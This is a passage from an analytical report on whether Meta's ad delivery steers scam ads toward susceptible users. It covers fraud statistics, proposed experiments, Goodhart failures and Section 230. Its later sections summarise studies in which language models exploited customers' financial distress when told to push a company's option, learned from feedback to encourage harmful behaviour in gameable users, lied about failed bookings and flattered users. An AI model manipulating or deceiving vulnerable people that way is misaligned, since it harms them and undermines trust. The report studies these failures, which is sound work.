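One such count helps with the steering argument. In *The Scam Ad Machine*, a study for the security software company Gen, Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.5 million ads on Meta's platforms in the EU and Britain over 23 days. Nearly 31% of the ads linked to a scam, phishing or malware page, but those ads received only about 3% of the views, or roughly 67 views per scam ad compared with more than 1,000 for each of the others.

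An ad with 67 views produces almost no responses for a delivery system to learn from. If Meta's system steers ads like these, it must be using the ad's content, users' histories or responses pooled across many copies of the same ad. A few scam ads may also have received most of the views, in which case the average of 67 understates how many responses those ads produced.

### An experiment that could settle the question

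A convincing experiment needs a scam ad, an honest ad for comparison and a way to identify susceptible viewers. Researchers cannot ethically defraud anyone, but they can run an ad that looks like an investment scam and leads to a page warning that such offers are fraudulent. Jeff Horwitz's test for Reuters worked similarly.

The regional method that Imana and colleagues used for race would also work for susceptibility. Tens of thousands of volunteers would take a test on telling real offers from fake ones. The researchers would build one audience from low scorers in one set of regions and high scorers in another, then swap the regions and repeat. Meta's location report would show which group saw the ad, and Meta would not need to know anyone's score.

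Four ads would run at the same time with equal budgets. Two would look like scams and two would offer a genuine investment. In each pair, Meta would be asked to find people who will complete a form for one ad and to reach as many people as possible for the other. The invented percentages below show the share of viewers who scored badly on the test, in an audience where half did.

| Ad | Aimed at completed forms | Aimed at reaching the most people |
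|---|---|---|
| Looks like a scam | 62% | 51% |
| Honest | 54% | 50% |

In this example, optimizing for completed forms raises the susceptible share of the scam-like ad's audience by 11 points, from 51% to 62%. The honest ad's share rises by 4 points, which suggests that susceptible people respond somewhat more to ads of any kind. The other 7 points of the scam-like ad's increase are specific to that ad.

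If both ads rose by 11 points, the system would be steering the scam-like ad the same way as the honest one. If neither ad rose meaningfully, the steering argument would be much weaker, at least for that kind of scam.

The timing of any gap in delivery would help explain its cause, and Imana and colleagues collected delivery figures at least once an hour. A gap in the first hour, before many people had filled in the form, would suggest that Meta's analysis of the ad or users' histories caused it. If the gap grew as the forms came in, that would be evidence of the feedback loop.

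The experiment would be affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between two ads, researchers would need about 1,240 viewers per ad. Detecting a two-point gap would take about 7,700. Comparing all four ads, as in the table, would take twice as many viewers per ad. Most of the expense would come from recruiting the volunteers. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with different scams, since a fake job and a fake cryptocurrency may attract different victims, and a single picture can change an ad's audience. People who volunteer for tests may also be warier than average.

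### What only the platforms can see

Meta could run a simpler test on past scam ads, without showing anyone new ones. It would start with ads that had default targeting and that it later removed as fraudulent. For every auction that one of these ads entered, Meta would replace the action rate it predicted for the user with the ad's average predicted rate, then recalculate which ad would have won. If the real audience contained more susceptible people than the recalculated one, the predictions were steering the ad toward them.

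This approach is imperfect because rival advertisers might have bid differently if the scam ad had lost more often, and a recalculation cannot fully undo what the system had already learned. It would still separate the effect of prediction from the effects of price and the advertiser's choice of audience, which no outside study of real scam ads has done cleanly.

Only Meta has the necessary data: the predicted action rates, the bids, the quality scores, the auctions each ad lost and the conversions the fraudster reported. It also knows who clicked on scam ads in the past. It may not have a record of who then lost money, because the payment often happens elsewhere. Banks have that information, and Meta already shares some data about fraud with them.

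Public data is much more limited. Meta's Ad Library keeps political ads for seven years and shows how much the advertiser spent and roughly how many people saw each ad. The Tech Transparency Project could study scams aimed at people over 65 in this detail because the scammers had registered their ads as political. Most other ads disappear from the library when they stop running.

Even a complete archive would have to record which version of an ad each viewer saw. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* describes scammers who submit a harmless ad for running shoes, wait for Meta to approve it and then replace it with a fake endorsement from a Canadian politician that links to a cryptocurrency scam. A researcher who relied on the approved version would misclassify the campaign as a shoe ad.

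## Whether the people reached are easier to defraud and lose more money

The panel study by Ali and colleagues found weak signs that Facebook shows more deceptive ads to some age and ethnic groups. To learn whether uneven exposure to these ads leads to more harm, researchers also need to know who is easy to defraud, who loses money and how much.

Much of the American evidence comes from the Consumer Sentinel Network, a database in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public and other organizations. The number of losses that a group reports depends on three things:

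reported losses = scams encountered × chance of losing money × chance of reporting the loss

Sentinel data don't show why one group reports more losses than another. A group that reports more could encounter more scams, fall for them more often or be more likely to complain.

### Who reports losing money

People aged 60 and over report losing money less often than younger adults, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), which adjusts for the size of each age group. They file far more reports of scams that failed, and about 74% of their reports in 2024 involved no loss. The FTC says older people may be better at recognizing scams or more willing to report the ones they recognize. Scammers may also contact them more often.

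The age group more likely to report losing money depends on the type of scam. In 2025 older adults were more than four times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to fake tech support and 48% more likely to report a loss to a romance scam, according to Novak (2026) in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*. But adults under 60 are much more likely to report losses to online shopping, investment and job scams, according to Fletcher (2025) in *FTC Data Insights*.

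Shopping and investment scams often begin with a social media ad, and the older people critics worry about most are not the ones who most often report falling for them. A delivery system that showed fake job ads to 70-year-olds instead of 30-year-olds might reduce the number of victims. Age is therefore a poor guide to susceptibility unless researchers also know what kind of scam an ad promotes.

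The FTC reported in April 2026 that 28% of 2025 loss reports that named a method of contact involved social media. Reported losses from these scams were $2.1 billion, about eight times the 2020 figure. People lost more money to scams that started on Facebook than on any other social platform. The true totals are higher, partly because the FTC collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown.

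Social media accounted for 40% of the loss reports from people aged 18 to 29, 32% from those aged 30 to 59, 29% from those aged 60 to 69, 23% from those aged 70 to 79 and 14% from those 80 and over. These percentages are shares of each group's reports, not rates per person, and they don't account for time online, so they don't show that social media scams mainly hurt the young. If people 80 and over reported losses as often as people aged 18 to 29 but spent a quarter as much time on social media, they would report 40% more social media losses per hour of use.

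Many of these scams also involve no ads, since some fraudsters use fake profiles or hacked accounts. More than 40% of people who lost money to a social media scam said it began when they ordered something they had seen in an ad. Most of them paid for goods that never arrived. Investment scams took more money, $1.1 billion, and often started with "an ad or post", but the FTC does not separate ads from posts. The share of the money that scammers obtain through ads is unknown.

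### Who loses the most

Older people lose more money when they are defrauded. In 2025, people aged 60 and over reported a median loss of about $900, and those aged 80 and over reported a median loss of $2,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026).

Most of the money is lost in a small share of cases, which the median does not show. According to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026), about 123,000 older people reported losses in 2025, totaling just over $3 billion. The average loss was about $24,000, or 27 times the median. Losses above $100,000 made up only 6% of the reports but 70% of the money.

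These very large losses have also grown fastest. The table shows the number of loss reports from people aged 60 and over.

| Size of loss | 2020 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | 39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | 183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | 351% |

The number in the bottom row rose again in 2025, to 6,769, with an average loss of roughly $310,000. One such loss equals more than 300 typical ones. A delivery system could therefore greatly increase the total harm by reaching a few more of these people, and an audit that only counted the ads each age group saw would probably miss the increase.

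A large loss does not mean that someone was easy to fool. Baby boomers hold about 51% of American wealth and millennials about 11%, as Novak points out, so a scammer who empties an older person's account usually gets more. Wealth could also affect whom fraudulent ads reach, because a fraudster who asked Meta to maximize the total value of purchases and reported each payment would be asking for people with more to lose, whether or not they were easier to fool.

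Many of the largest losses have little to do with ads. In the typical case that Money Talks News describes, someone posing as a bank or a government agency says that the victim's savings are in danger and must be moved somewhere safe. In 2024 the median loss among older adults was $2,210 for scams that began with a phone call and $650 for those that began on social media. But calls and ads can overlap, since many tech support scammers place online ads under the name of a company such as Microsoft to get people to phone them.

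### How under-reporting distorts the figures

Few victims complain to anyone who would pass the complaint to the FTC. In surveys of mass-market fraud, 4.8% of victims said they had told a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a local nonprofit that handles complaints about companies. The FTC economist Devesh Raval measured this more directly by comparing customer records from nine FTC cases with the complaints in Sentinel. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

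This difference can badly distort a median. Suppose 700 victims lose $200 each and 300 lose $5,000 each, so the true median loss is $200. At Raval's rates, about 14 of the people who lost $200 and 20 of those who lost $5,000 would complain. The median reported loss would be $5,000, which is 25 times the true median. Real losses vary more smoothly, but surveys do find much smaller losses than Sentinel does. In a 2017 FTC survey, the median victim lost $100.

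The FTC estimates the true cost of fraud by dividing reported losses by the share of losses it thinks people report. The table shows a reconstruction of its two estimates for 2024, for all ages.

| Size of loss | Reported losses | True losses if 6.7% of the largest are reported | True losses if all of the largest are reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15 billion | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
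| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.79 billion | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Total | $12.8 billion | $196 billion | $31 billion |

The entire gap between the two totals comes from the largest losses, and none of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. Shame or hopelessness might keep people from reporting the loss of their life savings, though few would keep quiet if they expected to get the money back. For older adults alone, the range was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion in 2024 and, according to Rijo, $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion in 2025. These estimates are far too uncertain to show how the true cost divides between age groups.

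Age comparisons are also limited because only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 gave the person's age. When the FTC made its reporting website easier to use, the share of reports from older adults rose more than that of any other age group, so older adults may have been undercounted before. Relatives or caretakers filed about 16% of the 2024 reports for people aged 80 and over, compared with 2% to 4% for people under 60. Reports filed by relatives or caretakers describe larger losses at every age, which may help explain why the oldest group has the highest median loss.

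*Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) cites Raval's finding that fraud victims in heavily Black areas were about half as likely to complain as other victims. Complaint rates were also lower in heavily Hispanic areas. If Facebook does show more deceptive ads to Hispanic users, as the panel study suggests, complaint data would understate the resulting losses.

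### Whether one loss predicts the next

Some people lose money to fraud more than once. The FTC describes victims of fake investment platforms who then paid other scammers to help them recover the money. This second scam works only on people who have already lost money.

Fraudsters also pay for information about likely victims. Epsilon, a large data broker, agreed to pay $150 million to settle criminal charges that it had sold lists of vulnerable consumers to people running sweepstakes, astrology and psychic scams. According to Bian and colleagues, the scammers used detailed data to find susceptible people and target them repeatedly. The case shows that criminals thought some people were worth approaching again, but not how much more likely those people were to pay.

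An earlier loss plausibly predicts the next one better than age does, because older people are more at risk from some scams and younger people from others. Sentinel's age figures cannot be used to test this, because they count reports and do not follow people over time. Researchers would need to compare the later losses of people of the same age who had and had not already lost money, and check whether that gap was larger than the gap between age groups. Some victims become more careful after a loss, which would make the first loss a weaker predictor.

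An earlier click on a scam ad is probably a weaker sign that someone is easy to defraud than an earlier loss. Most people who registered in the scams that Qurium studied never deposited money, and presumably many more clicked without registering. People who click on scam ads could still be much more likely than average to lose money.

### What happened when Apple limited tracking

On April 26, 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Only 17% of users had agreed by March 2022. Android did not add this requirement, so if tracking had been helping fraudsters, fraud should have fallen more in places with many iPhones.

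Bian and colleagues tested this with complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that handles disputes with financial companies. They estimated each zip code's iPhone share from the phones of people visiting local shops and banks. The average was 46%, and the middle half of zip codes ranged from 39% to 52%. They then compared monthly complaints from January 2019 to June 2022, using a model that can be written as:

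log(expected complaints per 1,000 residents) = zip code effect + county-and-month effect + β × iPhone share × after

"After" is 0 through April 2021 and 1 from May. The zip code effect removes lasting differences between places, such as residents being more willing to complain. The county-and-month effect removes anything that changed across a whole county, such as news of a local fraud. β measures whether complaints changed more in zip codes with more iPhones once Apple's limit took effect.

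In the August 2025 revision of the study, a zip code with an iPhone share 10 percentage points higher had 6.1% fewer complaints than it would otherwise have had. Fraud complaints were rising nationally, so the result describes a slower rise, not necessarily a fall. For example, if complaints rose from 100 to 120 in a zip code where 40% of phones are iPhones, they would rise from 100 to about 113 in one in the same county where 50% are. The average zip code had about five complaints a month per 100,000 residents, so a 10-point higher iPhone share would mean roughly one fewer complaint every three months in a place with 100,000 residents.

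People in areas with many iPhones tend to have higher incomes and more education, so fraud might have changed differently for them even without Apple's change. Several checks make this less likely to explain the whole result. Complaints in areas with more and fewer iPhones followed similar trends before the change and began to diverge within two months of it. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in April or December 2020, around the time of large pandemic payments, and found no such decline in areas with more iPhones.

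Congress's 2017 repeal of privacy rules had the opposite effect. The rules would have required internet providers to get consent before sharing sensitive customer data. After the repeal, complaints rose by 3.9% to 5.7% more in areas whose providers collected one standard deviation more data.

The evidence that Apple's limit reduced complaints is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate shrank by up to half when the researchers let the effects of income, education, age and other local characteristics change after April 2021. The estimate has also changed greatly between drafts. The July 2024 version, *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2024), gave a 13.3% decline for the same difference in iPhone share.

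The effect was much smaller for fraud in general. Complaints in Sentinel, which covers far more kinds of fraud than the CFPB data, fell by 1.1% for each 10 percentage points of iPhone share. From this, Bian and colleagues calculate that Apple's limit on tracking prevented about $274 million of reported losses a year. They multiply the effect by the 83% of iPhone users who refused tracking, but an estimate based on iPhone share already reflects how many refused. Without that step, the saving would be about $330 million, or 5.5% of the $6 billion that people reported losing in 2021.

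### Why the tracking result says little about ad delivery

A criminal who buys a stolen password can use it without deceiving the victim. In one FTC case, Ideal Financial Solutions bought the bank details of people who had applied for payday loans and took money from their accounts without permission. The company could do this whether or not the victims saw an ad, so their susceptibility to scam ads played no part.

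The tracking study mostly concerns fraud of this kind. About half of the CFPB complaints were against the three large credit bureaus, often over false information in a credit report, which can appear when someone takes out a loan in another person's name. The declines were mostly in complaints about account takeovers, identity theft and other misuse of personal data. On dark web markets for stolen information, prices for data from phones rose after Apple's change, which suggests that such data had become scarcer.

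Apple's limit could still have affected scam ads, because it reduced the data that ad networks received from other companies' apps. With less data, a platform might be worse at finding people who would respond to a scam, but scammers might also win more ad slots, as seems to have happened in the YouTube experiment by Mai and colleagues. The 1.1% decline in Sentinel combines any such effects with the drop in identity theft.

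Researchers could begin to separate these effects with access to Sentinel, which records how each scam began. They could test whether losses to scams that started on social media fell more in areas with many iPhones, then run the same test on scams that started with a phone call. A larger fall for social media would suggest that tracking had helped scammers find victims there. Steering could still exist if there were no difference, because Apple's rule still lets Meta use what people do inside Facebook and Instagram.

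### Linking ads to losses

The study by Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti comes closer to ad delivery. It found that F-rated sellers were more common behind targeted ads than in search results, which fits the FTC's finding that many social media losses begin with an order placed through an ad. But a badly rated seller may be slow or incompetent rather than fraudulent. The study also compared products rather than the people who saw the ads, so it does not show whether the worst sellers reached the people who were easiest to fool.

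To show that steering causes losses, researchers would need to know which ads each person saw, how vulnerable that person already was to fraud, and whether they lost money afterward. The main American sources each cover only part of this information.

| Source | Ads seen | Susceptibility | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook panel by Ali and colleagues | Yes, for each person | No | No |
| FTC fraud reports | Only how the scam began | No | Yes, if the person reports it |
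| App-tracking study by Bian and colleagues | No | No | Complaints and reported losses by area |

To link people's ability to spot scams with the ads they see and the money they lose, researchers could test volunteers on spotting scams, record their ads for a year and then ask about losses. The FTC estimates that over 10% of American adults fall victim to fraud each year. If 28% of those frauds began on social media and 40% of these began with an ad, about 1.1% of adults would lose money to a social media scam ad in a year. The study would need a much larger panel than the 132 people Ali and colleagues used, since only one or two people in a panel that size would have such a loss.

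Suppose the annual risk is 0.75% for people who see few scam ads and 1.5% for people who see many. Researchers would need about 3,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. They would also have to compare people with similar test scores and savings, because people who see more scam ads may already be easier to fool or have more money to lose. With the volunteers' consent, researchers could use bank records to find some losses that people were too embarrassed to mention.

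## Whether this is an optimizer pursuing the wrong objective

Even if researchers proved that Meta's system steers scam ads toward susceptible people, they could disagree about what had gone wrong. One diagnosis comes from AI safety research. An optimizer needs a measurable target, but what its designers or users want is often hard to measure, so designers give it a proxy objective, a measurable quantity to maximize instead. An ad system can count clicks and purchases, but it can't easily tell whether people were later glad they had clicked or paid.

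### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The system chooses ads by how likely people are to act on them.
2. The platform treats those actions as a sign that the ads are valuable to users and advertisers.
3. For honest ads, this is roughly right.
4. For scam ads, more actions mean more harm.
5. Nothing in the objective represents that harm.
6. Better prediction therefore makes the harm worse.

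The system roughly maximizes actions, but it is closer to maximizing value to the advertiser. The auction also takes account of the bid, and advertisers can tell Meta that some people are worth more to them than others. In an example from Meta's guide for developers, a business finds that men aged 25 to 44 are worth 60% more over time than other customers and raises its bid for them by 60%. For a fraudster, value means the amount of money taken rather than the number of victims.

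The ad auction is meant to maximize "value for both people and businesses", according to *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook*, a guide from the advertising technology company Marin Software. The evidence that it does so for honest ads is mixed. In the study by Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, targeted ads served people better than random products but worse than a search.

A proxy can also track the real goal across all users but mislead in particular groups, a risk that *PROXIMA* (2026) raises for experiments with online products. Suppose that responding to an honest ad benefits a person by $5 and responding to a scam costs $100. Of 1,000 responses, 900 come from ordinary users, and five of those are to scams. The other 100 come from susceptible users, and 25 of those are to scams. The average response benefits the user by $1.85, so the proxy looks sound, but the average response from a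 susceptible user costs that user $21.25.

The missing harm is easiest to see in a formula. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026), a paper on fairness in ad delivery, models a platform that gains α when a user acts on an ad, expects this to happen with probability *p*, and would gain β by showing something else. Looking only at its own gain, the platform should show the ad when:

*p* × α > β

If each action also costs the user an average of *h*, a platform that counted this cost would show the ad only when:

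*p* × (α − *h*) > β

The call-center records that Qurium analyzed suggest how large *h* can be. Each registration was worth about $71 to the affiliate but led to an expected loss of about $1,000, because one in 14 ended in losses averaging at least $14,000. With α at $71 and *h* at $1,000, the left side is negative for everyone, so a system that counted the losses would not show the ad to anyone.

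Platforms rarely know that an ad is a scam. But at these figures, a 7.1% chance of fraud would make the expected loss as large as the bid. That is far below the 95% at which Meta bans an advertiser, although a ban is more drastic than withholding one ad. The calculation also leaves out what users would gain from an honest ad.

Meta's auction objective accounts for some harm, through the quality score and the higher prices charged to suspected scammers, but it represents that harm badly. Better prediction most plausibly makes matters worse for susceptible people when the fraudster reports actual payments. It does not always do so, since it may also find bargain hunters who never pay, or keep predatory ads away from the average user.

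### Which kind of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect more precisely as optimization destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they describe four ways this can happen. The advertising examples below are illustrations.

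| Type | Why the proxy fails | Example in advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors | The ads with the most responses include many that oversell |
| Extremal | The relationship breaks down at extreme values | The people most likely to bet include compulsive gamblers |
| Causal | An intervention raises the proxy without raising the goal | An app puts ads where people tap them by accident |
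| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the proxy | A fraudster designs an ad to get responses from people who will lose money |

Scam ads best fit the adversarial type of Goodhart's law. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the measure equals the real goal plus another quantity, *X*, and an adversary picks cases in which *X* is large. Here, *X* is the response that comes from deception. Suppose 1% of viewers respond to an honest ad because the product suits them, and 2% respond to a scam because it fools them. If the bids and quality scores are equal, the scam wins the auction.

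The fraudster doesn't have to send the platform false data, because the victims really did fill in the form or pay. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) treats sending false data as a separate failure called input spoofing.

Some machine-learning researchers use the term "adversarial Goodhart" differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it for cases where the trained system itself manipulates the proxy. In ad delivery, the adversary is the advertiser, and there is no sign that the delivery model manipulates the proxy.

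Optimizing an imperfect measure can bring diminishing benefits without doing harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works out when it becomes harmful. If the gap between the measure and the goal follows a normal distribution, the problem stays mild. But if extreme gaps are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the highest-scoring cases, a higher score can mean a worse result.

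Many fraud losses are far larger than is typical, and fraudsters can bid more when they expect to take more, so some of the highest bids could come from the most harmful ads. Testing this would require the platforms' bid records.

### What happens when an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general reason to expect trouble from incomplete objectives. It models a designer who cares about several things and a system whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one thing eventually means giving up another.

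One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The table shows one possible path, using invented starting values and assuming that no quantity can fall below zero.

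| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout. The designer's total rises at first, which makes the objective look well chosen, then falls below where it began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually leaves the designer arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one thing the objective omits can get bad enough. Ads meet these conditions only in part. Ad slots are limited, so a slot that goes to a scam can't go to a shoe shop. But the harm to a victim is limited to their savings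 and whatever they can borrow. The theorem also doesn't establish how long optimization helps before it starts to do harm, so a platform could still be in the period when it helps.

The theorem applies to a fixed objective, but platforms revise their rules. In the same model, a designer who keeps updating the objective to include what currently matters most can guarantee improvement if the system neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than the designer can react.

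The theory assumes that the designer cares about what the objective omits. If a platform's managers cared only about revenue, they would not consider it a mistake to leave out users' losses. Whether the objective is wrong therefore depends on whose goals it is supposed to serve.

### The objection that the client is to blame

When a fraudster asks Meta for the phone numbers of people who might buy a fake investment, Meta's system finds them. Defenders of the platform can argue that the system did what its customer wanted, and that the problem is the customer's misuse of it. On this view, the system is no more to blame than a locksmith's tools are when a burglar tricks the locksmith into opening a door.

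The comparison with a locksmith is weaker than it looks. A locksmith doesn't claim to work for the homeowner as well as the customer, whereas Meta wrote the ranking rule and included a quality score on behalf of the people who see the ads. A platform that claims to serve users as well as advertisers fails by its own standard when it gives a fraudster what they asked for.

An experiment with chatbots shows why it can be hard to tell a bad client from a bad system. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models advise a company's customers. They recorded which of two options each model recommended when it had no business goal, then told it to get the customer to choose the other one. In one scenario, an airline customer who was short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund when it had no goal,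 but when told to steer the customer to the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. Among the nine open-source models, the rate of such exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned money trouble than when they said money was not an issue. Distress raised the rate by 6.7 points. The client's basic instruction only named the option to promote, so the models identified the vulnerabilities to exploit themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol rarely complied, pushing the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

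The customers in this experiment were scripted, so it doesn't show how many real people would have given in. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which chatbots with a hidden objective advised real people. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the chatbots as helpful. A quality score based on viewers' reactions could likewise miss scams, because people may react well to ads that mislead them.

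### Whether the failure survives without fraudsters

Ad delivery could steer ads toward vulnerable users even if every advertiser sold a lawful product honestly. Suppose a licensed bookmaker runs truthful ads and asks the platform to maximize the total value of deposits. Of every 100 new customers, two are compulsive gamblers who deposit $5,000 a year each, and the other 98 deposit $100 each. The two compulsive gamblers deposit slightly more than the other 98 customers combined. A system that predicts deposits accurately would assign each of them 50 times the value of an ordinary customer, even if the bookmaker never asked for people with a gambling problem.

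This is an extremal failure, in which a signal that is useful at ordinary levels becomes misleading at extreme ones. Removing every fraudster would not fix it. Mild interest in betting may be a fair sign that someone will enjoy it, but very strong interest may be a sign of addiction.

A bookmaker who wanted to avoid compulsive gamblers could still attract them by choosing this goal, so the problem is not limited to bookmakers who want to profit from addiction. This suggests that the objective leaves out harm to users. Adding it would be hard, though, because harm is harder to define for lawful products than for fraud. Some people who bet heavily can afford it and don't regret it.

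There is some experimental evidence that pressure to sell can produce deception even when no fraudster is involved. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches for electronics. Simulated customers compared pairs of pitches, and the models learned from the winning ones. Both models came to misrepresent the product in a larger share of their pitches, although they had been instructed to stay truthful.

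The effect was small. The paper's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but its results table shows that these figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. The other method increased it by 14%, to 2.60%. Human judges preferred the second method's pitches to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to simulated customers.

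El and Zou studied how models write ads, not how delivery systems choose who sees them. Meta has both kinds of system. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta staff trained to write ad text. If similar training made honest advertisers' text more misleading, the delivery system could show that text to the people most likely to believe it.

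### A chatbot that learned to find vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the closest controlled parallel to steering in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training, to win approval from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. They then trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and repeated the process.

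In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like gambling, drugs or theft. Most users approved of sound advice, but some "gameable" users approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior. Notes on these users described them as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

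The notes may have made this too easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other versions in which half the users were gameable. In one, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red faster than it had those described as gullible. In another, the chatbot began with identical information about both groups, so it had to work out during the conversation who was gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

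The result with favorite colors is the most relevant to ads. It shows that a system can single out vulnerable people without any concept of vulnerability, as long as it can observe a trait that correlates with vulnerability, and ad platforms can observe far more traits than favorite color.

The experiment also shows how targeted harm can escape notice. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but it led a chatbot for booking travel and events to stop lying about failed bookings and start discouraging people from booking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that training models not to manipulate people has had mixed success.

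No real users took part, and the researchers designed the feedback to reward harm. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real people give such feedback. Evidence from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) supports that assumption. For *Who's in Charge?*, they searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for replies that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem was distorted beliefs, which occurred in severe form in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This doesn't show that Claude had learned to seek out vulnerable users.

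Companies have seen milder versions of this problem in their chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. The update had done well in tests with a small number of users, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a chatbot in public use, reports that its developers decided against training directly on such ratings because users often gave a thumbs-up as they said goodbye, so the ratings rewarded flattery. Both companies were concerned with their chatbot's general behavior, and neither reported that the chatbot had singled out vulnerable people.

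### How ad delivery differs from the chatbot

The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment wrote the harmful messages itself. An ad delivery system normally chooses who sees a message that the scammer wrote, though Meta's tools for generating ad variants narrow this difference.

The two systems also have different training objectives. Training pushed the chatbot toward replies that earned higher ratings, and changing what users thought could raise those ratings. A model that estimates action rates is trained to be accurate, and making a person easier to persuade does not improve its accuracy. The pressure toward harm comes from the auction, which uses those estimates to pick the winning ad.

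No public evidence shows that an ad model represents users' susceptibility to scams. It may have learned only that people who clicked on one get-rich-quick offer tend to click on the next. Meta could ask volunteers to take a test on spotting scams, then check whether the model's internal data predicts their scores better than their past clicks do. If it does, engineers would still need to find out whether the model uses that information to rank ads. The experiment with favorite colors suggests that steering could occur whether or not the model represents susceptibility.

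There is also no sign that the delivery system deceives anyone, as the chatbot did when it told users that failed bookings had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning sometimes included plans to manipulate the user, though they caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. An ad delivery model produces estimates and rankings, and nothing in the public record suggests that it hides its behavior from Meta's engineers. Meta's employees, rather than the delivery system, made scam ads harder for Japanese officials to find.

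## Whether the law treats delivery as neutral

A platform can deliver every ad by the same rule and still send scams to the people most likely to fall for them. American courts have mostly looked at the rule rather than the result, so a delivery system can count as legally neutral even if it has this effect. The main reason is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from many lawsuits over what other people post on them, including ads.

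### Section 230 and its tests

In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early internet service, as the publisher of a user's libelous message because it had removed other offensive messages. This gave websites a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded with Section 230, under which a website may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides.

The leading ruling on scam ads is the Ninth Circuit's *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), from the federal appeals court that covers California. Under its test, Section 230 protects a company when three conditions hold:

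1. The company provides or uses an interactive computer service, as Meta does.
2. The lawsuit treats the company as a publisher or speaker.
3. Someone else provided the information.

The second condition depends on the legal duty that the company supposedly broke. Section 230 does not apply if the duty comes from something other than publishing, such as a promise or the company's role as a product designer. In an earlier case, the court let a suit against Snap proceed over a design that allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. But Section 230 applies if the duty would force a company to monitor what other people post.

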